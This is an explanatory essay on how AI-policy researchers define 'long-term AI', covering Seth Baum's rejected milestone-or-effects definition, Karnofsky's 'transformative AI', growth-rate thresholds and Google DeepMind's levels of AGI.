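# Defining long-term AI by major milestones or transformative effects

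## What the definition says and why its author set it aside

Researchers in AI ethics and policy use "long-term AI" to mean artificial intelligence well beyond the systems of their own day, and "near-term AI" to mean systems already in use or soon to follow. The labels literally refer to time, but writers have also used them to sort AI by what it can do, how far it changes society and how confident anyone can be that it will arrive. A system can be long-term on one of these scales but not on another.

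In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in the United States, considered defining long-term AI as "AI that achieves major intellectual milestones and/or has large and transformative effects". He called this definition plausible and gave a reason for wanting it, but chose a different one, under which long-term AI begins at human-level intelligence. He covers all of this in a single paragraph, so much of his reasoning stays implicit.

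Researchers use the key terms loosely. *Narrow AI* works in one domain or on a limited set of tasks, as a chess program does. *Human-level AI* has general intelligence at least equal to a human's, where "general" means roughly that it can think across many domains and adapt to new goals. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, though researchers disagree about exactly what that requires. Baum uses "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions, found that authors use such terms both interchangeably and inconsistently. The line between narrow and general AI has also become hard to draw. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines narrow AI as a system that performs a single narrow function and reports that most experts still put ChatGPT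 in that class, but the paper also says that ChatGPT does well at writing, mathematics and general knowledge.

### Presentists and futurists

The question of what long-term AI is grew out of a dispute over which AI deserves attention. Baum (2016) described two groups in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One wanted immediate action on superintelligent computers, meaning machines smarter than humans across a wide range of domains. It thought the possible catastrophe was large enough to justify this even if the machines were decades or centuries away. The other group thought the fear was speculative and preferred to work on existing AI. Baum named the groups in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). *Presentists* hold that attention "should go to existing and near-term AI", and *futurists* hold that it "should go to the potential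 for radically transformative long-term AI". He added that this was a generalisation and that some experts accept both claims.

In Baum's account, the futurists came first. Early researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long. When those predictions failed, the field entered a quiet period known as an AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow systems that worked. The presentist camp dates from then. In the 2010s, the success of deep learning made both camps more confident because it produced useful applications and made grand projections seem less fanciful. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the futurists' views to a wide audience, and a backlash followed. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that such worries were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial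 intelligence today", by which she mainly meant discrimination and inequality.

Some of these exchanges confused the question of when AI would arrive with the question of how much was at stake. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that an event that distant can still be worth caring about. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, described hostility between the camps and warned that inconsistent use of the two labels risked fuelling it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide itself a mistake. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes a milder position. It keeps the organisation's work on present and near-future AI and accepts that long-term risks are serious, but objects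 to the outsized attention that AGI receives.

Baum's 2020 paper offers the medium term as common ground between the near-term and long-term perspectives on AI. Its central hypothesis is that there is an intermediate period in which AI and its social issues are important from both perspectives. Testing this hypothesis requires saying where the near term ends and the long term begins.

### Six ways to draw the line

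Baum lists six dimensions along which one could do so. On each of them the medium term falls somewhere between the two ends.

| Dimension | Near-term end | Long-term end |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The earliest span of years | The latest span of years |
| Feasibility | Already feasible | Hardest to achieve |
| Certainty | Developers clearly can build it | Most uncertain and speculative |
| Capability | Least capable | Most capable |
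| Impacts | Mildest (arguably) | Most extreme |
| Urgency | Most urgent (arguably) | Least urgent |

The order in the impacts row depends on how impacts are counted. Baum compares the impact of each period's AI on society in that same period, and supposes that this impact grows from the near term to the medium term to the long term. Someone who thinks that only present people matter morally, or who discounts future effects as economists often do, may instead rate the impacts of near-term AI as the largest. Someone who credits each period's AI with all of its later consequences will also rate early systems more highly, because their effects have longer to run. Baum sees merit in these alternatives but keeps the original order. The choice matters for defining long-term AI by its effects, because under the other ways of counting, later AI may not have the bigger effects.

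Presentists tend to appeal to feasibility, certainty and urgency. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars", and the legal scholar Ryan Calo pointed to pressing challenges "in the very short term". Futurists appeal to capability and impacts, as Good did in the 1960s when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could be the last invention people need ever make. Definitions by date are rarer, and Baum gives only one example, Etzioni's 25 years.

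Baum then takes his two definitions from different rows. Near-term AI is AI that already exists or that people are actively developing "with a clear path to being built and deployed". This is a feasibility definition, covering any AI that needs no major research breakthrough. Long-term AI is "AI that has at least human-level general intelligence", which is a capability definition.

Neither definition mentions a date, and Baum accepts some odd results of this. The United States plans to fly the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. If engineers fitted it with current algorithms and never replaced them, those algorithms would still be near-term AI in the 2050s. Baum also notes that long-term AI could appear within 25 years if the early estimates in four surveys he plots are right. Those surveys, mostly of AI researchers, give estimates for human-level or superhuman AI that span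 many decades.

### The catch-all definition and its motive

Baum immediately notes a problem with the human-level definition: "there may be narrow AI systems that are appropriate to classify as long-term". His example comes from Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who list "wide-scale loss of jobs" as a long-term issue separately from superintelligence. A set of narrow systems, each good at one kind of task, might put a great many people out of work even though none has anything like general intelligence. A human-level threshold would exclude those systems from long-term AI, however large their effects.

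This is the reason for the alternative, which Baum describes as "more of a catch-all definition". An AI can meet it by achieving a major intellectual milestone (the *milestone condition*) or by having large and transformative effects (the *effects condition*). The "and/or" between them means that one is enough. A program that settles a famous open problem in mathematics would qualify even if it made no difference to anyone outside the subject. So would scheduling software that reorganises half the economy without achieving any intellectual milestone. The definition is therefore at least as easy to satisfy as the easier of its two conditions. It presumably also covers everything that the human-level definition does, since building a human-level machine would be a major intellectual milestone.

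The job-loss example gives the effects condition only limited support. Baum observes that the most widespread job loss may require AGI, and quotes the writer Martin Ford, who finds it hard to imagine what work would remain for people once machines could think and conceive new ideas as well as humans do. If so, the extreme case falls under both definitions and cannot help anyone choose between them. The example supports the catch-all definition only in a middle range, where narrow AI displaces enough workers to transform a society but leaves plenty for people to do.

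The job-loss example does not explain the milestone condition, and Baum gives no separate motive for it. His 2018 paper contains a likely one, because there he finds two roots of futurism. Some futurists have an intellectual ambition to build a machine with general intelligence, which one of them called "the grand dream of artificial intelligence". Others start from an ethical concern for the far future and come to AI because they believe it could change the course of civilisation. The milestone condition suits the first outlook, and the effects condition suits the second. Baum does not draw this connection, but it would explain why a definition meant to capture what futurists care about has two conditions joined by "or".

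### The argument against it

Baum's case for setting the definition aside takes three sentences. Laid out in steps, with one missing premise supplied, it runs:

1. The words "major", "large" and "transformative" are vague.
2. AI systems that exist at the time of writing arguably meet the definition.
3. Existing systems are near-term AI by Baum's own definition, so the catch-all definition would class the same systems as near-term and long-term at once.
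4. A definition in terms of human-level AI avoids this, and Baum adopts it "while noting the case for the alternative definitions".

The argument depends on an unstated premise about overlap. A definition that existing things satisfy is a problem here only because the paper is about the medium term. If some long-term AI already exists, the long term has begun, which leaves no clear interval between it and the near term for presentists and futurists to share.

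Vagueness alone can hardly have been why Baum set the definition aside. He concedes that his definition of near-term AI also depends on vague words ("clear", "major" and "straightforward"), says that different contexts may call for different ways of defining them, and keeps it. His preferred threshold isn't sharp either, though he does not raise that objection to it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls "human-level artificial intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" poorly defined, and proposes "transformative AI", meaning AI with very large effects on society whether or not it thinks like a human.

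Baum's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about current systems, for which he offers very little support. He names no system that meets the catch-all definition and does not indicate which of its two conditions he has in mind. He may hint at an answer when he discusses the legal scholar Edward Parson and his colleagues, who distinguished medium-term from near-term AI partly by medium-term AI's greater scale of application. Baum replies that near-term AI is arguably already applied at a large scale. That might point to the effects condition, though wide use is not the same as transformative effects.

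He also introduces the claim with "Indeed" and qualifies it with "arguably", and neither word settles what role the claim plays. He may have meant current systems only to illustrate how little the vague words require. In that case, a stricter reading of "large" or "major" would exclude the systems of 2020, and the definition could survive. Or he may have thought that AI had by then done things that count as major or transformative on any fair reading. A stricter reading would then serve only to keep the long term in the future, and it would be more natural to conclude that some long-term AI had arrived.

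Baum also ties all his terms to "the vantage point of the time of this writing (2019–2020)" and says that what counts as near-, medium- or long-term can shift over time. His own definition depends on this proviso more than he acknowledges. Once somebody builds human-level AI, it will count as both near-term AI, because it exists, and long-term AI, just as the systems of 2020 arguably would under the catch-all definition. Classifying AI from the viewpoint of 2020 keeps the classes almost separate, though Baum allows that the earliest estimates for AGI may fall within the near term. The same proviso means that any judgment about whether existing AI meets the catch-all definition must specify a date.

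### What later writers did with the choice

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use Baum's definitions of near-term and long-term AI word for word and place mid-term AI loosely between them, with room for overlap. They acknowledge that some researchers criticise such distinctions, but reply that the terms can be useful "if defined precisely". They argue that existing and near-term AI could, even without AGI, raise the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by influencing information security and the balance of power among states, companies and the public. A capability threshold suits this argument because, if large effects were enough to make AI long-term, a near-term system that raised this risk would also be long-term AI, and the contrast between near-term systems and AGI would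 be much harder to state.

Baum himself kept to the same boundary in *Artificial Interdisciplinarity* (2021), a paper on AI that helps researchers work across disciplines, where he contrasts "intermediate-term" systems with systems that have human-level general intelligence. But his own institute, GCRI, summarizes *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* by describing long-term AI, "roughly speaking", as AI that "could radically transform the world", and gives human-level AGI only as an example. This effects-based description is closer to the definition Baum rejected than to the one he adopted.

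Others declined to draw the line at human-level AI. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) describe the near-term/long-term split as fuzzy and say they do not take a long-term perspective to be concerned only with AGI. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) applies "long-term" to impacts instead of systems. It uses the term for large and long-lasting impacts, such as a change in the likelihood of human extinction or a totalitarian regime that AI helps to entrench for an extremely long time.

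## The case for defining long-term AI by its effects

Baum's only support for the effects condition is the example of job loss. Holden Karnofsky had made a fuller case four years earlier in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post giving the background to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritize the risks of advanced AI. He starts from a funder's concern with how many people any cause affects and how deeply. He chose the term "transformative AI" to sort AI systems by their impact, and put aside debates with little bearing on that, such as whether a machine could have human-like consciousness or emotions.

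### Effects without human likeness

A human-level test can miss important systems because AI's abilities are uneven. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, notes that current AI has very different strengths and weaknesses from a person. It expects future systems to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks but still worse than people at others. Such a system would fail a human-level test, even though its effects on the world would come mostly from the tasks it does best.

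Karnofsky gives three examples. An AI that could analyse the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Another might speed up work in one highly important field and be of little use elsewhere. A third might reduce the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data and so make surveillance far more powerful. None of these systems would need most human abilities.

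The effects might also come from many systems at once. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone describe a future in which separate AI services collectively perform most economically relevant tasks. Each service would fall short of a human-level standard, even as the economy changed. They also cite an early precedent for judging AI by its effects. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon discussed, in purely economic terms, machines that could substitute for any human function in an organisation.

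Karnofsky thinks that AI with general human-level ability would likely count as transformative too, so his term covers nearly everything that the human-level definition does, plus the cases it misses. He says "likely" because a human-level machine might in principle change very little, for instance if nobody deployed it.

The case for this definition depends largely on whether narrow abilities could produce effects on this scale. One reason to doubt that they could is that the slowest steps in a process limit its overall speed. Suppose that AI makes a fraction *f* of the work in a research project instantaneous and leaves the rest as slow as before. The project can then speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*), which is two if *f* is one half and ten if *f* is nine tenths.

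In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report the economist Ben Jones's finding that such bottlenecks, including physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption, would constrain innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. Jones concludes that covering a broad range of tasks matters more than being superhuman at a few. If he is right, the largest economic effects require breadth, and the effects-based definition is closer to the human-level one than Karnofsky's examples suggest. The two definitions still differ, because a collection of narrow systems could supply that breadth. Research bottlenecks are also much less of an obstacle to surveillance, where a state only needs to watch people more cheaply than before.

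### What "transformative" has meant

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected four early definitions of transformative AI, which differ more than the shared term suggests.

| Source | AI counts as transformative if it ... |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2016) | brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution" |
| Dafoe (2018) | is advanced and might cause "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" |
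| Horowitz (2018) | goes beyond "a narrow task" but "falls short of achieving superintelligence" |
| Zhang and Dafoe (2019) | is advanced and might, in the long term, have effects "as profound as the industrial revolution" |

Michael Horowitz's definition is based on capability rather than effects. It covers any machine between narrow AI and superintelligence, even one that changed nothing. It excludes superintelligence itself, which the other three definitions would presumably include. Allan Dafoe's is the broadest of the definitions based on effects. A radical change in power is enough by itself, so a weapon that overturned the military balance would qualify even if it made nobody richer. But he gives no standard for "radical". Karnofsky gives one by comparing AI with the two largest transitions he can think of, and Baobao Zhang and Dafoe use only the more recent of the two.

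A note by Open Philanthropy stresses that its use of "transformative AI" implies a much larger change than people ordinarily and legitimately mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". A consultancy may be right that AI is transforming finance without making any claim about transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

Karnofsky recognised that his short definition left much to judgement, and he added a longer one. AI meets it by fitting any of these descriptions:

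- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.
- It could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of world wages, without human help and at a similar cost to employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

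The first two descriptions begin with what the AI is *able* to do. Karnofsky had to reintroduce capability to make an effects definition easier to check. His tests still differ from a test of human likeness because they concern only work that matters to the economy or to science, but the two approaches are less distinct than the short definition implies.

Fixing the list of jobs in 2016 avoids a problem with other automation thresholds, such as the investor Vinod Khosla's proposal of 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) points out that the tasks people do change in response to automation. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800, yet people still have jobs. Unless a threshold is tied to a fixed year, it keeps moving further away as people take on new tasks.

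Some recent economists have gone back to defining transformative AI by comparison with humans. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, take it to be easily proliferated AI that surpasses human intellectual capacities in most domains. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) requires machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and describes this bar as somewhat higher than the one for AGI. These are reasonable assumptions for studying an extreme scenario, but they don't support defining transformative AI by its effects, because they exclude the less human-like systems that the effects condition was meant to capture.

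### Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that AI should be judged by its effects on society and try to make the word "transformative" clear enough to use. They look to the history of technology for features that large changes share.

Their account centers on *practically irreversible change* in some trajectory of human life or progress. Following the economist Aviel Verbruggen, they call a change irreversible if its effects last a long time, if undoing it would be impossible or enormously expensive, and if it makes, ruins or damages something that has no working substitute. They say "practically" because nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change qualifies if no group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available.

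Change can become irreversible in this sense because people come to depend on a technology. Eliminating electricity now would disrupt healthcare and trade and very likely kill huge numbers of people. Change can also become irreversible because a technology alters incentives. States that know how to build nuclear weapons have to take them into account in any conflict between great powers, whether or not anyone uses them.

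Requiring effects to be irreversible can exclude problems that matter to presentists. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave racial and gender bias in computer vision and language software outside their framework. They argue that humanity's considerable progress on such problems over the past century suggests the problems are reversible to a significant degree. Kate Crawford included discrimination among the "very real problems" she accused the futurists of neglecting. A definition based on irreversible effects can therefore leave out serious effects of AI, even though it shifts attention from machine minds to society.

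Irreversible changes can differ in *breadth*, which is how many aspects of life and society they affect. Economists call technologies with very broad effects *general-purpose technologies*. These start with much room for improvement and eventually become widely used, with many uses and many spillovers, which are benefits in other parts of the economy, such as new products that the technology makes possible. Electricity is the usual example. Cheap power led to the light bulb and the telephone, and allowed many industries to change how they worked. An invention with a single use tends to raise productivity only until everyone has it, whereas a general-purpose technology keeps leading to further inventions. Nuclear technology usually isn't counted as general-purpose because it affected fewer parts of life, mainly warfare and infrastructure.

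The second scale is *extremity*, or how large a change is relative to its time. Electricity altered nearly everything, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that it did not by itself shift the main measures of human progress as the industrial revolution did. They plot world GDP and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years, and both curves turn sharply upwards around the industrial revolution, even on a logarithmic scale. The two scales often rise together, and the authors use them to define three levels.

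| Level | Breadth | Extremity | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain or sector, such as warfare or education | No minimum given | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | No minimum, though a pervasive rise in productivity is a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
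| Radically transformative | At least as broad as the level below | Radical change in measures of progress and well-being, or reversal of a trend that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

All three levels require only the *potential* for such change. None requires human-level intelligence, though the authors think human-level AI could lead to the highest level.

The lowest level is easier to reach than its nuclear analogue suggests. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone motivate it with technologies that have an extreme impact on a narrow but important part of life, but the definition does not mention extremity. Their discussion of irreversibility includes the QWERTY keyboard, which has been the standard for well over a century although many people consider it suboptimal. An AI tool that locked an entire profession into an awkward file format would have narrow effects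 that are hard to reverse, so it might satisfy the definition, but few people would call it transformative. Requiring a minimum size of effect at the lowest level would fix this.

No single technology serves as the analogue for radically transformative AI. Historians don't agree that even steam power, the obvious candidate, was decisive in the industrial revolution. Changes of that size seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other social factors. The authors respond that AI may be unusual because it is a method that leads to a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. They also don't assume that each level of transformation leads to the next. Nuclear weapons never led to a broader transformation, and radically transformative AI might arrive without milder versions as a warning.

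AI surveillance could fall on more than one level, depending on how governments used it. Software that recognises faces and searches messages lets a state watch many more people with the same number of officers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that widespread use of such software could irreversibly change the powers of the state, policing and privacy, and they class this as narrowly transformative. They acknowledge that the impact would be much wider if surveillance made authoritarian rule robust, since a government that no one could remove would control far more than policing. That would fit the middle level. Their definition of the highest level would seem to cover a world in which such governments spread and undid long-standing gains in human well-being, though they do not take the example that far. Karnofsky allows that a leap in surveillance might count as transformative in his very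 demanding sense, depending on its consequences. The technology could be much the same at each level. As Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe, whether surveillance irreversibly changes a government's ability to suppress dissent depends more on politics than on technology.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing AI could reach their lowest level of transformative AI without further technical advances, and gave surveillance and swarms of armed drones as examples. For the middle level, they looked mainly to two developing techniques: large language models and offline reinforcement learning, which trains a decision-making system on stored records instead of live trial and error. They considered it plausible that transformative AI would arrive within a decade, and left open whether broad adoption of current machine learning might be enough. Their paper first appeared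 in 2019, but the current version cites research from 2021, so its "existing AI" includes some systems that Baum could not have known about when he wrote.

The framework helps interpret Baum's phrase "large and transformative effects". "Transformative" could plausibly mean irreversible, and an effect can be "large" by being broad or by being extreme. On this reading, a system could meet the effects condition at the lowest level but fall far short of it at the highest.

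### Thresholds in growth rates

Comparisons with the industrial revolution are hard to apply while change is under way. Economists have tried to replace them with numbers, usually a rate of economic growth. Growth is a fairly natural measure because, according to AISafety.info, the agricultural and industrial revolutions increased it many times over. AI that multiplied the growth rate again would be comparable in that respect.

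*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses a threshold of this kind. It defines transformative AI as AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity by at least three to five times its historical average, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who writes about technology and innovation. *Total factor productivity* measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth as the growth left over after accounting for additional hours of work and capital, which RAND, a research organisation, calls the "residual". Economists usually use this residual as a proxy for technological progress.

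The definition does not make clear whether the minimum is three times or five. If, for example, total factor productivity had grown by 1% a year in the past, the threshold would be between 3% and 5% a year. Output per worker would grow faster than that, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. In the standard textbook model, with a third of income going to capital, output per worker eventually grows one and a half times as fast as total factor productivity, or 4.5% to 7.5% a year in this example. These figures are only a rough guide, since extensive automation could change capital's share of income.

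Work on *explosive growth* uses a much higher standard. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a proposed threshold of 30% annual growth in inflation-adjusted output, taken from an Open Philanthropy report. They describe this as about ten times the average rate of the industrial age.

The difference between such rates is easier to grasp as a *doubling time*, the number of years an economy takes to double in size. An economy that grows at a constant annual rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*T* times its original size after *T* years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *T* gives

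*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is a decimal, so that 3% is 0.03.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7 years | 1.1 |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles more than once in a typical parliamentary term and grows about 470-fold in those 23 years. The two proposed thresholds therefore imply very different economic outcomes. AI that tripled productivity growth could meet the 2025 definition and still fall far short of explosive growth.

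A growth threshold also excludes some effects that most people would call large. The compilation *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes an estimate that generative AI could raise US productivity by 15% over about ten years, adding around $4.5 trillion a year to the economy. Spread evenly, that adds about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, after which the economy stays larger but grows at its earlier rate. The same compilation describes a scenario by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) in which AI raises productivity by 18% over ten years and also adds one percentage point to growth permanently. Only the permanent increase changes the long-run rate. In an economy growing at 3%, it would shorten the doubling time from about 23 years to about 18.

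Whether growth of 30% a year is possible is disputed. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that once machines could do all economically valuable work, output could grow about as fast as computing power accumulates, which it puts at 20–30% a year historically. Human labour would no longer be scarce, so adding computers would be enough to add output. Jones's bottlenecks are a reason to doubt this, because the steps that computers could not speed up would limit the rest. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that recent models include both explosive and bottleneck-limited futures, and that automated AI research leads to explosive growth only under demanding conditions. A definition can refer to explosive growth without assuming it will happen. But if the sceptics are right, long-term AI defined by a 30% threshold would never arrive, whatever other effects AI had.

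These thresholds add speed to the idea of transformation. Karnofsky's short definition covers the size of the transition but not how long it takes, although the 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues says he requires it to happen over a much shorter time. A 2026 statement, which Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal helped to organise, also emphasises speed. It concerns a possible transformation larger than the industrial revolution and, according to Forbes (2026), describes the change as "unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". A growth rate captures speed well, but it is a poor measure of an equally large change that takes two centuries, as the industrial revolution arguably did.

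### Reading a threshold too late

One objection is that statisticians can confirm that growth has crossed a threshold only after the event, and a single good year could be a recovery from a recession. New technology makes the delay worse. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes the "productivity J-curve" proposed by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology often have to reorganise and retrain staff first. Official figures record much of the cost of this work but miss the intangible assets it creates, so measured gains come late. A society could be well into a transformation while its productivity statistics still looked ordinary. Karnofsky's long definition has a similar weakness where it depends on what people "ultimately" credit as the driver of a transition.

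An event can be worth forecasting even if nobody can confirm it until later. In 2016, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. His readers knew what he was forecasting because he had set a threshold for what counted as transformative.

People who need a warning can also look at signs that come earlier than growth. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues lists many, including:

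- the computing power and energy that go into AI;
- its performance on tests of economically useful work;
- how easily firms can substitute it for labour;
- wages and employment in the occupations most exposed to it;
- share prices and long-term interest rates.

Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and firms have more reason to borrow, and both tend to push rates up. The authors do not expect any one indicator to have a sharp boundary at which AI becomes transformative, and they want economists to read the indicators together.

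These signs help with the practical problem, but each has a weakness. Financial prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Test scores measure capability, and the authors themselves treat the relation between scores and economic usefulness as unresolved. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary, the 2025 agenda includes how to detect the early signs of an AI-driven growth explosion among its open questions. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use a growth threshold as an alarm, but a weaker reason to reject it as a definition, because a standard can be correct even when the evidence for meeting it arrives late. The delay is still awkward for Baum's purpose, since he needed to say which AI systems belonged to which period while those systems were new.

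### Political and military change

Growth figures can also miss changes in who holds power. Nuclear weapons transformed war and international relations without being a general source of economic growth. If a government used AI to make dissent impossible while its economy grew at 2% a year, a definition based on a growth threshold would not cover the change, but Dafoe's would, because it lists power alongside welfare and wealth.

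Growth figures are incomplete even as a record of economic life. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that GDP systematically misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* reports Daron Acemoglu's warning that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains. A growth threshold may therefore understate some benefits and overstate others.

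The economists who propose such thresholds can reply that they set out to study the economic side of AI and do not claim it is the only side. The nine challenges in the 2025 agenda of Brynjolfsson and colleagues include decision-making power and "geoeconomics", the use of economic strength for political ends. Under geoeconomics, Wladawsky-Berger lists questions about deterrence, alliances and the balance of power among states. But these questions are about what AI would do once it qualified as transformative. A collapse of nuclear deterrence would not itself count towards the productivity threshold. The economists' narrower aim explains why the threshold leaves out such effects, but does not correct the omission.

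A better response is to treat fast growth as sufficient but not necessary for the effects condition. If AI caused an economy to double every 2.6 years, it would be very hard to deny that AI's effects were large and transformative. If growth stayed at 3%, we would have to look at armies, elections and police forces as well as output to settle the question. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow for this by plotting war-making capacity next to GDP, and Karnofsky by letting weapons or surveillance qualify directly. Neither gives a threshold for political change like the 30% threshold for growth, so anyone who thinks AI has transformed the balance of power has to argue for it case by case.

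## The case for requiring human-level intelligence, and the claim that it is already here

Researchers can test a system's abilities before anyone deploys it, but nobody can show that AI has changed the balance of power until the change has begun. Abilities also belong to the system itself, whereas effects depend on who uses it. A human-level threshold would classify two copies of the same surveillance software alike, but a definition based on effects might not, because the software could be transformative under one government and not under another.

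Baum's choice also fits the way people usually talk about long-term AI. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* he observes that interest in the subject often focuses on human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone also found that examples of long-term issues often centre on AGI, and they cite a White House report that refers to "long-term concerns of AGI". But they add that the idea of long-term issues had broadened to include long-lasting consequences, such as the effects of transformative AI on international security. Baum's threshold therefore fits the futurists' older, core concerns better than the full range they were discussing by 2020.

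The threshold probably appealed to Baum mainly because it left the AI of 2020 on the near-term side. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, for example, played one game better than any human but could do nothing else. Later testing supports his judgement. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, 27% on a scale where 100% is AGI. Systems from 2020 would hardly have scored higher.

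Requiring human-level intelligence can exclude AI that has major effects, a drawback Baum recognised when he mentioned job loss. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of strategically important AI that might arrive before or after AGI. One is "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. If such a system could not remember the plot of a film, it would fall short of human-level general intelligence, so Baum's definition would not count it as long-term AI.

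### The DeepMind grid

"Human-level" does not specify which humans or which tasks, and the older definitions of AGI do not settle this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) credits Mark Gubrud with first using the term "AGI" in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain and could work wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition requires "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Whether AGI needs autonomy is still disputed.

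In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid with rows for levels of performance and two columns for generality, narrow and general. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions of both terms. *Performance* is how a system compares with humans at a given task, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance.

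| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach that level across most tasks, including learning new skills. High scores on some tasks do not make up for low scores on others. Suppose a model beats 99% of skilled adults at half of all tasks and 30% of them at the rest. Its average is above the 64th percentile, but it is not Competent, because it reaches the required 50th percentile on only half of the tasks. AlphaGo is "Virtuoso Narrow AI". According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the AI systems of about 2024 are at "Emerging AGI" on the grid.

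Whether long-term AI is already here depends on which row is chosen. If Emerging AGI is enough for Baum's definition, long-term AI had arrived by 2024. Competent AGI looks closer to what he meant, but it may be too strict a standard. If "skilled" means practised in the task at hand, hardly any individual person would qualify, since they would have to match the median translator at translating, the median surgeon at surgery, and so on for most tasks.

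The grid also simplifies generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the grid's two categories, "narrow" and "general", and propose five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

Google DeepMind has since worked on a way to measure progress. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

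- perception
- generation of outputs
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions such as planning

Problem solving and social cognition combine other faculties. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty, using tasks kept private so that developers could not train on them. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The result would be a profile showing what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

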